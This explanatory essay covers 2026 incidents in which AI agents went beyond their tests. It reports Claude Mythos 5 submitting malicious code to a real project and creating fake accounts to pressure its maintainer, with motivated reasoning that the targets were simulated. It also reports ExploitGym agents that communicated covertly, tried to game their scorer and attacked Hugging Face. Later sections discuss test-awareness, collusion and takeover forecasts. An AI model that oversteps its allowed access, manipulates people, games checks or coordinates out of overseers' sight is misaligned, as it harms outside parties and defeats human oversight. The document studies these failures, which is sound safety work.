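In a July 2026 test, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and had switched off the safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid the internet. These facts support LeCun's complaint about bad engineering, but they explain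 only why Mythos 5 could reach the maintainer, not why it attacked.

Mythos 5 may have made an honest mistake, since it had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

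After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. A clear instruction removed most of the behaviour, much as it did in the shutdown tests, but not all of it.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, from which Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task,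 though they say this is hard to establish.

Mythos 5 sought access to another person's project as a means to a small goal that someone had given it. It acted more like Omohundro's chess robot than like a machine driven by fear. Nothing in the investigation suggests that it was trying to survive.

### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't go through with an attack, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

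| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
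| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Of the two models at 0%, Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly found it too difficult. In the coffee robot's terms, Opus 5.5 seems to have been held back by W, and GPT-5.5 by c or a low chance of success. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often, and OpenAI's later models did. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

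Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost zero for the models released after it. But when the researchers replayed the original incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still attacked frequently, and only Opus 5.5 never did.

The newer models are also much better at recognizing tests. In the AISI study, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The newer Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

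If the falling rates reflect a real improvement, developers can make newer models less inclined to seek access they shouldn't have, as people who think intelligence has no direction of its own would expect. But if the models are mainly getting better at noticing tests, the rates are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Researchers could learn more from records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

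Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from the one at AISI, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. All four happened in security tests that an outside partner had built, and the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other cases as serious. Such incidents therefore look very rare, but few of those transcripts can have offered a comparable opportunity. SecurityWeek reported that AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

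### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident also took place in July 2026 and began with a security test. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a particular program through a specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting data hidden inside the program.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that the company called highly persistent, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

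The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break in. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the right answer for any task. But the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look like a real solution.

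According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents most often attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted computing infrastructure or credentials that the group could share. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. But they joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

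As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the answer.

Some agents hurt their own chances of success to help the group learn how the scorer worked. They ended their runs early or took part in experiments that might make them fail. Some of them had already seen the answer to their task and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But agents also worked on shared projects that didn't help with their own tasks.

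One agent did much of the organizing. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and other agents passed parts of its work on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that originated with it. It had taken over the organizing from the agent that started the message board, which had the same task but a smaller budget.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their later compromise of some of OpenAI's own systems.

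### Which predictions fit

The agents broke into a company's computers to do better on a test, which is close to what Omohundro expected of his chess robot. They sought access, information and allies, though nobody had told them to. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, calls the episode "exactly what has been predicted".

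Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is an even closer match for the ExploitGym agents. They had their answer within hours, then spent days making sure it would count, and attacked another company as part of that effort. Their limited task didn't prevent this, although Drexler expects systems with limited tasks to have little use for extra resources.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents that summer gathering resources, investigating their own mortality and sacrificing themselves for others. The sacrifices fit less well with a drive to survive or a concern only for one's own score, because we wouldn't expect agents with either motive to volunteer to end their own runs.

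The sacrifices make more sense if the agents cared about the group's results. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and ending its run would raise the chances of 700 others by one percentage point each. Ending the run would lose 0.05 expected passes for the agent and add 7 for the others, which is a loss if it counts only its own score but a net gain of 6.95 if it counts everyone's. This fits Bostrom's point that no particular copy of a software agent has to survive. The handover from one organizer to another with a larger budget also preserved the project but not the agent in charge of it.

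OpenAI had given each agent its own task, and the convergence thesis doesn't explain why the agents cared about one another's scores. This concern may have come from training the model to collaborate, or from human writing about teams and comrades. Either way, it looks like an aim that nobody intended for this test, and LeCun's remark that the agents only did what people had asked doesn't account for it.

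Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that AI agents currently act for purposes that people impose on them, whereas living things have their own. He sees only tiny hints that this is changing. But the convergence argument can apply to a system that has no purposes of its own in Shea's sense. The goal of passing the test was certainly imposed, and it was enough to produce the attack.

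This one incident is limited evidence for the convergence thesis. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the message board, although many of the others may never have found it. At least one agent that learned of the attack refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The thesis is about agents with many different goals, whereas nearly all of these agents had the same goal and ran on the same model. Arepo criticizes people for using the attack to support the thesis.

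Both this incident and the one at AISI also happened during hacking tests. The agents already had instructions to break into software, so breaking into different software was a fairly small departure from them. An agent that attacked another company to finish a bookkeeping task would be stronger evidence of convergence.

### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the incident a major warning. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated for days, whereas six months earlier the typical known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test or looking up answers it wasn't supposed to see. She thinks the incident was more than half the way from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. After another jump of the same size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this by about February 2027. Later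 models could then join the operation while the company handed over more and more of its work.

Cotra told Axios that relying only on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. This is a good answer to people who blame the incident only on a badly built sandbox. Containment has to improve every time such agents do, whereas agents that don't want to get out are much easier to contain.

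Her forecast is less certain than her account of the attack, because there is no scale for measuring how close agents are to a takeover. The agents in July also had a goal that would end with the test, while a hidden operation lasting months would need a goal that lasted as long. Agents might get such a goal from loyalty to other agents or from the longer tasks that companies are starting to assign. But that would change the kind of goal they have, as well as increase the scale.

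### Yudkowsky on talking and acting

Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a model that talks to people, and seems to want to obey them, does not control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg passed on reassurances from Berlin that he probably believed, and learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began. The Soviets would have been wrong to judge Germany's plans by his sincerity.

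The AISI experiments are the best evidence for this view. When asked, Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm a real person, then attacked anyway. Most of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues put in the same situation showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. If Yudkowsky is right, we can't infer much about an agent from its answers to a questionnaire, or from a polite refusal like the one Thorstad got from GPT-4o.

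However, "not in charge" may be too strong. A written order not to attack reduced Mythos 5's attacks from every run to about one run in eight, so what the model understood in words still had a large effect on what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. This explains the same gap without dividing the model into two parts, and more of that training on long tasks might then narrow it.

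### Breunig on deliberate training

Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, complains that news reports emphasized what the agents did and hardly mentioned the people who trained them. AI companies have spent years making agents persistent and good at working with other agents. OpenAI's job listings describe the models it is training as "persistent, proactive intelligence". In July OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but its new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways out.

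Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, similarly says that OpenAI was training the model to collaborate and to persist even when a task seemed impossible, and that it sometimes accidentally gave the model impossible tasks. Patel also describes the agents as a series of secret civilizations. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objects to this description, as does the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things but thinks Patel's language misleads people about what they are.

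Breunig's history is persuasive and supports part of the directionless view. The persistence came from training that people chose, so it wasn't an automatic result of greater intelligence. But Soares expects danger to arise in this same way, with developers rewarding persistence because long tasks need it. Breunig's claim that the software followed instructions is less convincing, since the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

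If developers trained models to be persistent, they may be able to train in some limits too. Anthropic has measured how its models respond to impossible coding tasks, where the right response is to say the task can't be done and stop. Breunig reports that the company changed its training to discourage cheating on these tasks. ExploitGym's impossible tasks also called for the model to say so and stop.

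### Taylor on misguided power-seeking

Taylor thinks a model could develop a preference for power from the characters it learns to play or from reinforcement learning, and then pursue power through plans that couldn't work.

The attack on Hugging Face fits half of this description. The agents were skilled enough to break into a company's systems, but they misjudged whether this would help them, because the check they feared didn't exist. This should worry people who take comfort in the thought that an AI would attack only when it could win. Taylor recommends paying more attention to "option control", which means limiting what a model can do, because this helps even when the model's judgement is poor.

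There is less evidence that the agents sought power for its own sake. They mostly sought access to learn about the scorer, which is an instrumental reason even if it was mistaken. A tendency to seek power for its own sake should persist after power stops being useful. OpenAI could test for this by rerunning the benchmark in a properly sealed environment and truthfully telling the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. Agents that cared only about passing would submit the answer and stop, while agents that had learned to value access for its own sake would keep trying to get more.
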